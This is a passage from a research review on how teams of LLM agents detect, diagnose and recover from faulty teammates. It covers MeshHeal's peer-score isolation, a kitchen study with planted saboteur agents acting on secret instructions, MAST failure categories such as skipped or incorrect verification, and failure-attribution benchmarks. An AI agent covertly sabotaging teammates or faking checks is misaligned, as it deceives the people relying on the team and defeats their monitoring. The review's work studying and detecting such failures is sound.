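The problem may affect how we read some earlier results. In one of Guan and colleagues' experiments, on school maths problems, the five candidate agents were the same DeepSeek model, each with a different prompt. Their system learned to take 59 per cent of its plans from one agent, but this alone doesn't show that the others would have planned worse.

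### How well MeshHeal works

The main experiment has six agents. Three agents have each ability, and no single agent has both of the abilities a task needs. Healthy agents use gpt-oss-120b, the weakest of the 19 models in Wu and colleagues' teamwork benchmark. The team does 252 tasks with every agent healthy. Two agents then switch to a weaker and far smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, and the team does 252 more tasks of the same types.

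Chen and colleagues ran this on BBH, competition problems from MATH, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using five random selections of tasks for each. Besides the systems above, they tested SAC, in which three teams refine their answers and vote, and AutoGen, in which a manager delegates all the work. Tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, largely determine the cost.

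| System | Accuracy with all agents healthy | Accuracy with two agents degraded | Tokens per task with two agents degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 0.831 | 0.839 | 51,000 |
| Symphony-Coord | 0.827 | 0.807 | 115,000 |
| SAC | 0.822 | 0.746 | 178,000 |
| RAPS | 0.800 | 0.653 | 48,000 |
| AgentNet | 0.729 | 0.557 | 43,000 |
| AutoGen | 0.787 | 0.424 | 15,000 |

AutoGen's result is partly due to the set-up, because one of the two degraded agents was its manager. MeshHeal's small improvement after the failures is no larger than the variation between runs.

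MeshHeal's lead over Symphony-Coord comes mostly from MMLU-Pro, where it scored 0.814 against 0.742. It led by only about one percentage point on each of the other two benchmarks. With two other pairs of strong and weak models, it led by 4 points with one pair and trailed by 0.4 points with the other. MeshHeal used roughly half as many tokens in every comparison, so its token savings are more dependable than its gain in accuracy.

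Using a committee of reviewers and correcting low-scoring answers both improved accuracy. On BBH with two degraded agents, accuracy was 0.900 for the full system, 0.865 with a single reviewer instead of the committee, and 0.844 without the corrections. In a separate check of final answers, the correction step fixed 15 of 32 wrong answers and made 1 of 32 right answers wrong.

Chen and colleagues also compared three ways to detect a failing agent, using two pairs of models. With the first pair, a fixed pass mark wrongly isolated all four healthy agents. CUSUM, a standard method that adds up deviations over time, wrongly isolated two healthy agents with the first pair and missed one of the two failing agents with the second. Comparing agents with their peers produced no errors with either pair. The advantage of peer comparison is plausible, but the test covered only two teams of six agents.

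Another experiment let the agents recover. It measured three things:

- Detection delay is the number of tasks between the start of an agent's decline and its isolation.
- Closure means that, once isolated, the agent stays isolated until it has recovered, apart from probes.
- Reintegration delay is the number of tasks between the agent's recovery and its return to normal work.

The team did 630 MATH tasks, during which two agents declined and recovered at different times. The average detection delay was 8.0 tasks for one agent and 12.4 for the other. The six agents together produce about two outputs per task, so a delay of eight tasks is about three outputs per agent. MeshHeal achieved closure for both agents in all five runs.

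Reintegration took much longer, at about 46 and 45 tasks, because probes come at most once every ten tasks and the old low scores take time to drop out of the average. This caution does little harm when other agents can do the work, but it would do more if the isolated agent were the only one with a particular ability.

The other systems never fully isolated a failing agent, so Chen and colleagues count their detection delays as infinite. This is a little harsh on Symphony-Coord, since a team that can outvote a failing agent may not need to remove it. Over the 504 tasks after the first failure, Symphony-Coord's accuracy was 0.806, almost the same as MeshHeal's 0.812, but it used more than twice as many tokens.

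AgentNet and RAPS still scored well below their earlier levels after both agents had recovered. AgentNet fell from 0.794 before the failures to 0.563 in the final phase, and RAPS fell from 0.722 to 0.524. This fits the objection that an agent that gets no work can't improve its record. Symphony-Coord reached 0.873 in the final phase, slightly above MeshHeal's 0.857.

### Declines that are harder to detect

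The failures in these experiments were severe. Reviewers gave healthy agents' outputs an average score of 0.89 and degraded agents' outputs 0.08. MeshHeal also caught both failing agents when a more capable model, Gemma 3 4B, served as the weak model. But nobody has shown that it can catch a decline small enough to pass for normal variation, as Claude's did at first.

A decline that affects only one type of task might also go undetected. MeshHeal keeps a separate average for each type of task but gives each agent a single state. An agent that had become bad at geometry could move to the "watched" state after a geometry problem, then return to normal after an algebra problem. The experiments don't test this, because the degraded agents in them get worse at every type of task.

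A more basic weakness is that comparison with peers can't detect a decline they all share. If a whole team uses one provider's model and that model gets worse, the neighbours' average falls along with the agent's score, so the shortfall stays near zero. Regularly testing agents on questions with known answers would help, because the pass mark doesn't depend on the other agents.

Reviewers can also share the mistakes of the agents they review. A judge tends to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

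k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them worth about 3.5. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate models.

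MeshHeal's healthy agents all use the same model, so its reviewers are probably less independent than these panels. Sometimes only one suitable reviewer is available, and it fills both places on the committee. This limited independence is less of a problem for detecting an agent that has switched to a much weaker model, whose mistakes stand out, than for catching mistakes that healthy agents share. Even when every agent was healthy, about 17 per cent of MeshHeal's final answers were wrong after review.

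The tasks are also unusually well suited to review, because each has one right answer that a reviewer can often work out again. Competent reviewers may disagree about a market report or the design of a web page, so their scores on such work would be a noisier guide to whether the author had declined.

Finally, Chen and colleagues assume that an agent's health changes only between tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that single agents can go wrong within one long task. The first error tended to come early, and accuracy on the later steps never recovered. MeshHeal reviews each agent's contribution, but each of its tasks needs only two or three contributions. In a long project, the team would have to treat each subtask as a task, and a detection delay of eight or twelve subtasks might last for much of the project.

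*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a way to monitor an agent during a task by using CUSUM to look for a build-up of unexpected readings in the agent's signals. The method uses an LLM judge only when a case needs closer examination, so most checks need no model call and constant monitoring takes less computation.

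## Working out what went wrong and correcting it

MeshHeal's scores can identify a failing agent, but not what has gone wrong in the task. Removing a faulty database worker, for example, doesn't correct the wrong prices already on the page. Heo and colleagues used their four-player kitchen to study how agents get from suspecting a teammate to repairing the damage. Earlier experiments with faulty agents mostly let the others inspect a message before acting on it, whereas in the kitchen the cooking continues while the players talk.

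The study has 720 episodes, 30 for each combination of three maps, four kinds of team and two sets of instructions about monitoring. One kind of team has no faulty player. In the other three, Player 2, who brings tomatoes to the cutting boards, follows secret instructions to misbehave in a particular way. All the players use GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model from March 2026.

### Three kinds of faulty player

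The "Reneger" (Player 2) breaks its promises. For example, it agrees in chat to fetch tomatoes, then does another player's job. A teammate only has to compare Player 2's last promise with its next action to catch this.

Player 2, the "Misallocator", takes other players' jobs. It delivers its tomatoes but also takes over the pot that Player 4 is supposed to manage, and if anyone objects, it claims to be helping. Each action looks fine on its own because it helps make soup. To notice the problem, a teammate has to compare what everyone is doing with the jobs they agreed on. Heo and colleagues estimate that this work grows with the square of the team's size, since any two players' jobs might overlap. Four players make six pairs, and ten make 45.

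The "Disruptor" does its own job and what it says it will do, but it puts ingredients down on random empty tables instead of at the next workstation. Players often use tables to hand things over, so any one of these moves could be innocent. Together they cause extra walking and late soups, which a teammate can notice only by following the team's progress over many steps.

The table gives averages over 90 episodes for each kind of team, under the milder monitoring instructions. A problem counts as noticed once a teammate names Player 2, reports a fault in the cooking or proposes a change of jobs.

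| Player 2 | Soups served | Action at which a teammate noticed (limit 250) | Episodes where a teammate named Player 2 | Episodes where one message named Player 2 and described the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7.4 | – | – | – |
| Reneger | 6.0 | 47 | 90% | 61% |
| Misallocator | 6.3 | 42 | 88% | 54% |
| Disruptor | 4.7 | 77 | 97% | 31% |

The Disruptor took longest to notice and did the most damage, including when Heo and colleagues repeated the experiment with four other models, among them Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. But the Misallocator was no harder to notice than the Reneger, even though noticing it takes many more comparisons. The number of comparisons therefore predicts only part of the result.

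A fault later in the chain of work can take even longer to notice. In a small follow-up, teammates needed 138 actions, more than half the episode, to name a Disruptor that had Player 3's job of moving slices to the pots. Heo and colleagues think the early trouble looked like the fault of the players who supply the ingredients.

An ordinary program also helped these teams notice trouble. It monitored the game for signs such as a stalled pot and prompted an agent to speak, without telling it why. The agent then had to address one player by name, which probably raised the share of episodes in which someone named Player 2. Heo and colleagues coded messages only from episodes with a faulty player, so we can't compare this share with how often teammates name Player 2 when that player isn't faulty.

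### Naming the player and explaining the problem

Teams with a Disruptor named the faulty player more often than the other teams did, but their rate of serving soup barely improved afterwards. Teams with a Reneger recovered most clearly, and teams with a Misallocator recovered a little. Recovery tracked the number of messages that both identified the faulty player and diagnosed the problem, shown in the last column of the table.

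One message to a Reneger was "Player 2, the tomatoes are already in the pot—I'll go serve". It corrects the team's understanding of the kitchen and settles who will do the next job. A typical message to a Disruptor was "Player 2, bring the tomato slice to the board now". This names the right player but doesn't give the location of the missing tomatoes. In 64 of the 90 Disruptor episodes, agents made the same request at least twice without adding information. Even their more detailed messages tended to report the missing slices and not the cause, which was an ingredient left on the wrong table several steps earlier.

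Chat could not change what Player 2 did, and the message to the Reneger shows how these teams recovered. In 48 per cent of the corrective messages in Reneger episodes, the speaker changed its own plan instead of giving Player 2 an order, for example by offering to do the job itself. That was the highest rate for any of the three faults. Taking over the work could also suit a real gray failure, since a worker that has become worse at a task may not improve no matter how clearly the lead repeats the request.

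When Player 2 was a Misallocator and intruded on the other players' jobs, the others first tried to fit their own work around it. When they challenged it, it gave replies such as "If there's overlap, I'll take care of it", which turned the discussion to whose job it was. They told Player 2 to keep to its own work only after it had intruded repeatedly.

The link between message form and recovery is observational, because Heo and colleagues did not control which messages the agents sent. The Disruptor's fault is harder to explain and wastes more of the team's time, so it could cause both the poor messages and the poor recovery. A team that is already doing well may also find it easier to describe the state of the kitchen.

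Comparing episodes with the same fault removes some of this difficulty. Reneger teams that sent at least one joined message served 6.4 soups on average. The published averages imply about 4.8 for those that named Player 2 but never sent one. For the other two faults the gap was only about half a soup, which is small given that results under the same conditions typically varied by more than two, so the evidence is strongest for the Reneger. A direct test would be to put an accurate diagnosis into the chat of randomly chosen teams and check whether they recovered better.

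The coding may also be unfair to Disruptor teams. It requires the name and the description to appear in one message, so a team that worked out the problem over two messages gets no credit.

### The cost of watching too closely

If agents often fail to explain a problem, an obvious remedy is to require them to. Under the milder instructions, players were to point out a bottleneck and ask the player responsible for that job to deal with it. Under the stronger ones, whenever progress was clearly falling short, they had to name the player at fault, describe the problem and give an order.

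In teams with no faulty player, the stronger instructions cut output from 8.0 soups to 5.0. Players mistook ordinary delays for teammates' failures and issued unnecessary corrections. Each correction interrupted both the speaker and the recipient, though short delays would usually have ended on their own.

The stronger instructions seem to have helped against the Disruptor, raising output from 2.7 soups under the milder instructions to 4.8. But the study's other tables list output under the milder instructions as 4.7, and Heo and colleagues don't reconcile the two figures. The comparison of instructions uses 30 matched pairs of episodes for each kind of team, while the other tables pool 90 episodes.

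| Player 2 | Milder instructions, 30 episodes | Milder instructions, 90 episodes | Stronger instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 8.0 | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Reneger | 6.7 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Misallocator | 5.0 | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| Disruptor | 2.7 | 4.7 | 4.8 |

With the larger sample as the baseline, vigilance has almost no benefit against the Disruptor or the Misallocator, but it still reduces healthy teams' output by about a third. The harm is therefore much better established than the benefit.

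Even the more favourable figures don't justify constant vigilance. Suppose a fraction p of teams has a Disruptor and the rest have no fault. The stronger instructions raise average output only if

p × (4.8 − 2.7) > (1 − p) × (8.0 − 5.0)

which requires p to be above 0.59. With the baselines from the larger sample, p would have to be above 0.96. Very few real teams can be that unlucky in their colleagues.

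Talking sets a team back more than usual in this game because an episode lasts only three minutes. An unnecessary message does less harm to a software team that works for hours, although a false accusation may still lead it to redo good work. Heo and colleagues suggest making the evidence needed for a correction depend on the state of the whole task, such as the stock of ingredients or the rate of output. In the kitchen, a program could catch a Disruptor by counting tomatoes that leave the pile but never reach a pot, without anyone interrogating a teammate.

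### What goes wrong in ordinary teams

Heo and colleagues designed their faults in advance, whereas *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines faults that arise without anyone planting them. The team collected more than 1,600 logs from seven multi-agent systems. They read 150 of the logs closely and drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure, known as MAST.

Six of the 14 concern how agents deal with one another, and they made up about 32 per cent of the failures:

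- restarting the conversation and losing what the team had established;
- failing to ask when something is unclear;
- drifting away from the task;
- withholding information that a teammate needs;
- ignoring a teammate's input;
- acting in a way that doesn't match one's own reasoning.

Another three, which account for about 24 per cent of the failures, concern verification. An agent may stop before the work is finished, skip some or all of the checks, or check the work incorrectly. The remaining five mostly concern the task instructions and the system's set-up. They include repeating a step and not knowing when to stop.

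The percentages describe older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so they are a poor guide to how often today's teams make each mistake. Common mistakes also aren't necessarily harmful. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST categories to runs by three newer models and compared the failed runs with the successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66 per cent of failures and 14 per cent of successes. Repeated steps appeared in 71 per cent of failures and 59 per cent of successes, so they are a weak sign of failure.

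An incorrect check is harder to spot than a repeated step because it looks like success. If the tester in the online shop copies its expected prices from the database worker's output, every test passes even though the $20 book is still listed at $2,000.

The right list of failures also depends on how a team works. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some MAST failures, such as losing the conversation history, apply only to agents that share one process. Teams in which each agent keeps a private context don't have these failures, but they have others that MAST doesn't list.

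*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types. A sample of 50 runs was enough to find all the broader categories, but samples of 500 still missed about 5 per cent of the detailed types. Poor information sharing and refusing to revise an answer were among the rarest types.

A team that does the same job every day may need a much shorter list of possible failures. In *EAGER*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) examined the failures of RCLAgent, a system that looks for the causes of software faults. Two types accounted for 95 per cent of the failures, and neither appeared in the other two systems they studied. An agent in such a team could reasonably start by checking for the team's most common types of failure.

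### Finding the agent and the step

A failed run can leave a log of hundreds of messages, which is slow to read by hand. Automated failure attribution uses a program, often an LLM, to find which agent made the decisive mistake and at which step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines that step as the earliest one whose error ultimately makes the system fail.

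Identifying the agent that made a mistake is easier than identifying the step where it first went wrong. Suppose the shop's database worker reads the outdated description at step 6 and writes faulty code at steps 12, 19 and 25. A method that picks step 19 identifies the right agent but misses the original mistake. If someone then corrects only step 19, the worker still has the wrong information about the prices.

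Much of the research uses Who&When, a 2025 collection of 184 failed runs in which people marked the agent and the step at fault. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on it, including their own small model, also called ASCon. They trained this model on other labelled logs to estimate how likely each agent and step is to be at fault. They also gave its estimates to a much larger model as hints.

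| Method | Correct agent (%) | Correct step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, an older model | 55 | 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59 | 22 |
| ASCon alone | 46 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro with ASCon's hints | 67 | 43 |

The hints helped most with the longer logs, where DeepSeek V4 Pro found the right step in 2 of 58 runs without them and in 19 with them. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar benefit from picking out suspicious steps before an LLM reads the log. Across six methods, this raised accuracy by an average of 11.2 percentage points for identifying the responsible agent and 7.7 for identifying the step. Long logs apparently contain many distractions, and a filter that needs little compute can remove some of them.

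ASCon did far better on new logs from the collection it was trained on than on Who&When, finding the right agent in 81 per cent of runs and the right step in 63 per cent. The gap suggests that a team shouldn't expect a detector trained on someone else's logs to work as well on its own logs.

Without hints, stronger LLMs do better but are still unreliable. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on the 126 Who&When runs from automatically designed teams. The best of these, GPT-5.5, found the decisive step in 45 per cent of runs, compared with 12 per cent for random guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tested separately, scored between 45 and 50 per cent.

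Identifying the correct agent and step still doesn't explain what went wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested diagnosis on logs with 14 types of error similar to those in MAST. They used the F1 score, which is 100 for perfect results and falls when a method misses a fault or reports a false one. ASCon scored 86 for naming the faulty agents but only 32 for matching each one with the right type of error. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 73 and 11. As in the kitchen, naming the agent was much easier than explaining the problem. On unfamiliar logs, no method scored above 9 for the matched pairs.

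Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements. In the shop, one reviewer might blame the database worker for trusting an old description and another the lead for supplying it, since either agent could have prevented the failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that failures often have several plausible causes, and that tests with a single correct answer have made LLMs look worse at attribution than they are. *MAESTRO* (2026) likewise found that LLM judges can disagree about the cause of a failure even when they all get the team's final answer, the correct answer and the same definitions of failure.

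One way to identify the cause of a failure more reliably is to create the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro* exactly replays the beginning of a successful run and then injects an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection includes a run only if the error turned success into failure, so the cause is known. It contains 12,326 failed runs, some by teams and some by single agents.

But planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones. When Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real logs for one of their tests, the editing left a trace that a simple rule could detect perfectly, so they did not count the results from those logs as evidence.

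### Diagnosis during a run

Most of these attribution methods are designed for use after a run has ended. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes attribution as starting once a run has finished and someone has judged it a failure. In the middle of a task, a team has only part of the log, and the outcome is still unknown.

Jiang and colleagues tried to imitate a live run by cutting each log off at its first faulty step. ASCon identified that step in 58 per cent of cases, and Qwen3.5-Flash, an ordinary LLM, did so in 57 per cent. The test is less realistic than it seems because the faulty step is always the last one, so a program that always blamed the latest step would score 100 per cent. Every log also contains a fault, so the test can't measure how often the methods would raise false alarms when a team is working properly. The kitchen experiment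 suggests that false alarms could be harmful.

Zhao and colleagues tested methods for predicting failure early on both successful and failed runs, though only with single agents. They measured how well each method ranked failed runs above successful ones after seeing part of the log, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On customer-service tasks, no method reached 0.70, even with the whole log.

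On programming tasks, a method that used only the size of the run scored 0.79 after a quarter of the log. But failed runs in that collection tend to be shorter, and nobody can know that a run is a quarter finished until it ends, so an agent couldn't use the same signal while working.

EAGER is closer to what a working team needs. It compares each agent's finished reasoning with a store of past failures. If it finds a close match, it prompts the agent to reconsider or has the whole team revise how it works together. Zhang and colleagues report that detection takes about five seconds. That is long enough for about seven actions in the kitchen, but it hardly matters to a programming team whose steps take minutes. Other methods also avoid having a large model read the whole log. *StepFinder* (2026), for example, uses a language model only to convert the log into numbers, and a smaller model then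 looks for the suspicious step.

Diagnosis may therefore be fast enough to use during a run, at least in slower work. Accuracy is a greater obstacle than speed. EAGER's F1 scores for diagnosis were between 63 and 79 on three systems, and they depend on new failures resembling old ones. When Zhang and colleagues added EAGER to RCLAgent, RCLAgent's first answer was right in 30.2 per cent of cases, up only slightly from 28.5 per cent.

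Because diagnoses are this uncertain, an agent should check a diagnosis against the task before the team acts on it. The shop's tester can look up the $20 book in the database, see 2000 in the price column, and send that entry to the lead with its diagnosis. The lead can then confirm that the prices are in cents without first deciding which agent was at fault.

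## Deciding when to interrupt the current plan

A correct diagnosis helps only if the agents stop the work it has made obsolete. In the online shop, the page worker acknowledged the message that prices would arrive in cents, but then finished a spending chart designed for dollars.

An LLM agent usually picks an activity, such as building a chart or chopping onions, and sees it through. It can fail to respond well to new information that arrives halfway in two ways. The information may enter the agent's record of the situation without prompting it to choose again, or the agent may choose again but make poor use of what it knows.

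### Predicting a teammate and adapting to one

In rock, paper, scissors, a player who notices that the opponent always plays rock should play paper. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, had several open-weight models play against opponents that always made the same move, and separately asked the models to predict that move. Llama 2 70B predicted it correctly 96.8 per cent of the time but played hardly better than random.

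Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the understanding of what others know and intend. Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict another agent literal theory of mind, and the ability to respond well to that agent functional theory of mind. They measure the functional kind by regret, the reward an agent gives up by not making the best response:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the agent's reward in round t and r*ₜ is what the best response would have earned. With 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, random play against an opponent that always makes the same move falls short of the best response by an average of 1 point per round. Llama 2 70B fell short by 0.97 points, but would have fallen short by only 0.05 if it had played the best reply to its own predictions.

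Even when Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B what the opponent was about to play, it gave up 0.24 points per round. A simple learning program that started without knowing the payoffs or the opponent gave up only 0.08.

These models are old, and newer ones that reason before answering do better in some cases. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 gave up only 0.07 points per round against constant opponents, but 0.91 against opponents whose moves depended on its own. It still beat the learning program with both kinds of partner in a game where both players gain by coordinating, so the weakness depends on the game.

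A single agent can also fail to use what it knows about its surroundings. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked the small model gpt-oss-20b to fetch a key and reach a goal on a grid. In three of the failures they describe, the model walked into a wall even though it answered correctly when asked whether that direction was blocked.

Okcu and colleagues use "belief-action gap" to mean the value an agent loses by not taking the best action given its estimated belief, rather than Goel and colleagues' share of decisions. This loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model could reason before acting, even though its estimated belief about its position became vaguer. So reasoning seems to help a model use its information as well as gather it. The measurement is rough because it relies on an estimate of the model's preferences that predicted only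 45 per cent of its actions after reasoning, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among the four possible moves.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested one remedy, writing the belief into the agent's prompt, in games against an opponent with a hidden strategy. They estimated three models' beliefs about the opponent from the models' internal activity. In about 95 per cent of the games, the best reply to the estimated belief would have earned more than the model's own play. Putting the belief in the prompt changed the models' moves considerably but did not reliably raise their scores. The models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not reason in writing first. Okcu and colleagues found the larger loss under that same condition.

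Sobotka and colleagues also found that the models' beliefs responded less to new evidence as a game went on. Late in a long project, such an agent could be slow to recognize that a teammate has changed course.

### Earlier agents that model a partner

*ProAgent* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that plays the cooking game Overcooked and tries to anticipate its partner. At each planning step, an LLM reads and analyses a description of the kitchen, predicts what the partner intends and chooses a skill, which is a short activity such as filling a dish with soup. An ordinary program turns the skill into moves. If the partner does something different from what the LLM predicted, the system corrects the stored prediction or marks it as wrong. If the agent cannot carry out its own skill, the LLM works out which requirement is unmet and plans again.

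In one kitchen, ProAgent scored 204 points. Removing its predictions about its partner lowered the score to 184, and also removing its written analysis of the situation lowered it to 100. Most of the benefit therefore came from analysing the situation before choosing what to do.

Hypothetical Minds keeps several written guesses about another agent's strategy and scores each by how well it predicts that agent's behaviour. As Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, describe it, each prediction changes the guess's score V to

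V_new = V + 0.3 × (r − V)

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent trusts a guess once V reaches 0.7. A guess that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to get there. One wrong prediction then cuts its score from 0.76 to 0.23, and it needs three more correct ones to regain the agent's trust.

The system can therefore drop a failed guess quickly but takes longer to accept a replacement. Until then, each round of guessing takes eight LLM calls at the default settings, and two afterwards. In Cross and colleagues' cooking tests, Hypothetical Minds scored higher than the other systems with every partner, and its lead was clearest when the partner was competent.

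Both systems use their view of the partner mainly to make the next plan. In Goel and colleagues' version of ProAgent, the agent plans again only when its current skill ends, becomes impossible or runs out of time, so an agent walking to the sink keeps going even if its partner changes activity.

### How BayesBeliefAgent decides

Goel and colleagues' BayesBeliefAgent can interrupt a skill that is still going well when the partner's moves do not fit the agent's estimate of what the partner is doing. An ordinary statistical calculation produces the estimate and triggers the interruption, and the LLM then chooses a new skill.

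The agent begins with the partner's record in the current episode. Let C(s) be the number of times the partner appears to have completed skill s. The agent's starting belief, or prior, is

b(s) = (C(s) + α) / Σ (C(s′) + α)

where the sum runs over all the skills on the agent's list. The constant α, which Goel and colleagues set to 1, gives even a skill that the partner has never used some probability.

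Next, the agent watches the partner's latest moves, up to a maximum of ten. It works out L(s), the probability of those moves if the partner were carrying out skill s, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

b_new(s) = b(s) × L(s) / Σ (b(s′) × L(s′))

The agent doesn't know how its partner chooses moves, so it calculates L(s) from the moves it would make itself. A partner that takes an unusual route to the sink could therefore appear to be doing something else.

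Before making this update, the agent tests for a contradiction. It takes ŝ, the skill that was most probable under the old belief, and checks whether

L(ŝ) < θ

The threshold θ is 0.04. One odd move could be noise, so a contradiction leads to an interruption only if the situation also passes four checks, or gates:

- ŝ has been the most probable skill for at least three updates;
- the old belief gave ŝ a probability of at least 0.65;
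- the agent is in the middle of a skill;
- a cooldown of six steps since the last interruption has ended.

Suppose an agent's partner has chopped three times in this episode, washed dishes once and never plated a meal. The agent expects the partner to keep chopping, so it heads for the sink to wash up. Then the partner picks up a dirty plate and heads for the sink too.

| Partner's skill | Earlier count | Prior b(s) | Likelihood of the new moves L(s) | b(s) × L(s) | Updated belief |
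|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chop | 3 | 4/7 | 0.02 | 0.0114 | 0.08 |
| Wash | 1 | 2/7 | 0.42 | 0.1200 | 0.88 |
| Plate | 0 | 1/7 | 0.04 | 0.0057 | 0.04 |

The agent's old estimate was that its teammate was chopping. The teammate's new moves have a likelihood of only 0.02 under that estimate, so the agent detects a contradiction. If it ran the test after updating the estimate to washing, the likelihood would be 0.42 and it would detect no contradiction, even though both players are now on their way to wash the same dishes.

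Suppose the other gates are open. The old belief gave chopping a probability of 4/7 (about 0.57). A confidence gate of 0.5 permits the interruption, so the LLM can send the agent to chop. A gate of 0.6 would block it, and so would the actual setting of 0.65. The evidence of a change is equally strong either way, but a stricter gate requires the agent to have been surer of its old estimate.

After a blocked interruption, the agent may not get another chance to interrupt. It now expects the partner to wash dishes, so seeing the partner do so doesn't create a new contradiction. The agent could keep washing dishes itself until that skill finished or reached its time limit, normally 30 steps. It could also fail to detect a change if the partner switched activities very often, because the estimate would never stay the same for three updates.

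The contradiction test is also weak because L multiplies the probabilities of several moves and so shrinks as moves accumulate. Ten moves with a probability of 0.7 each give a product of 0.028, which is below the threshold even though each move was the most likely one. This probably mattered little in the experiments, where the agent interrupted itself fewer than ten times in an average episode of 2,400 steps. But a partner with more varied habits could cause false alarms, and averaging over the moves would be safer.

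### What interruption achieved

Goel and colleagues tested the agent in a version of Overcooked in which players make burritos. Its 12 partners were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results over many practice games. Four had various preferences about plating and washing (the logistics group), four about cooking, and four about fetching ingredients (the sourcing group). Each partner moved between activities but kept the same preferences throughout, so the experiment does not show how the agent would handle a partner that changed its overall strategy.

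The table compares BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent in three kitchens. Both use GPT-4o, a model from 2024. BayesBeliefAgent's result comes first in each pair.

| Kitchen | Correct estimates of the partner's skill | Belief-action gap | Switched to a fitting skill within three steps of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.79 and 0.78 | 0.20 and 0.41 | 0.66 and 0.39 |
| Ring | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.28 and 0.38 | 0.54 and 0.43 |
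| Forced Coordination | 0.61 and 0.60 | 0.42 and 0.47 | 0.31 and 0.26 |

In the Open kitchen, the two agents understood their partners equally well, but BayesBeliefAgent acted against that understanding half as often.

The second figure in each pair may not belong to ProAgent. Goel and colleagues also compare BayesBeliefAgent with a version of itself that cannot interrupt a skill. The differences in the gap match those from the ProAgent comparison to two decimal places in every setting, and one table's caption attributes the "ProAgent" figures to this version. If the caption is right, the near-equal accuracy is unsurprising, because both agents estimate the partner's skill in the same way. The comparison would then be better evidence that interruption helps, because the agents would differ only in whether they can interrupt a skill.

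The gap also depends on a fixed list of which activities fit together. Serving a finished burrito while the partner prepares meat counts as a poor fit, although serving is how the team completes an order. Passing an item to the partner never counts as a good fit, so the measure probably exaggerates the gap in Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the players and they have to pass each other ingredients.

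The rewards show more directly whether interruption helped. With logistics partners in the Open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent scored 1,533, compared with 732 for ProAgent and 608 for Hypothetical Minds. Goel and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

| Version of BayesBeliefAgent | Reward, Open kitchen, logistics partners |
|---|---|
| Full system | 1,533 |
| Uses the belief to interrupt, but does not show it to the LLM | 1,405 |
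| Shows the belief to the LLM, but never interrupts | 1,190 |
| No belief | 1,080 |

Making the agent choose again helped more than telling it about its partner. The version that only interrupts beat the version that only informs the LLM in seven of the nine combinations of kitchen and partner group, and tied in one. This fits Sobotka and colleagues' finding that adding a belief to the prompt does not reliably improve play.

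The evidence for higher reward is strong in only two of those nine combinations. With either logistics or sourcing partners in the Open kitchen, the full system beat the version that never interrupts by more than 300 points, and the 95 per cent intervals for the difference exclude zero. In the other seven, the results vary too much to show a benefit. With sourcing partners in the Ring kitchen, for example, the version with no belief averaged 607 and the full system 506, but the scores of the version with no belief had a standard deviation of 582.

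Interruption helped little in Forced Coordination, where BayesBeliefAgent averaged between 9 and 18 points. If the partner controls the only access to the ingredients, an agent may have nothing useful to switch to. The LLM also planned poorly there, so interrupting it could lead to another bad choice.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning did better overall, with at least one of the two, GAMMA or TALENTS, beating the GPT-4o version of BayesBeliefAgent in seven of the nine combinations. The result shows how much room the LLM agents had to improve, but not that GAMMA and TALENTS would adapt better to an unfamiliar job, because they had practised in this game. Replacing GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.2 raised BayesBeliefAgent's reward in only three of the six combinations in the Open and Ring kitchens.

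Only one of the two players in these tests is an LLM agent, but Goel and colleagues also ran a separate experiment that paired LLM agents with each other. In the Ring kitchen, two copies of BayesBeliefAgent scored 637, compared with 108 for two copies of ProAgent. In the Open kitchen, the BayesBeliefAgent pair scored 720 and the ProAgent pair scored 561, with a standard deviation of 675 for the ProAgent pair. This suggests that selective interruption can help when both teammates are adapting, at least in some kitchens, but a team of two is a very small test.

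### Comparing ways to trigger a new plan

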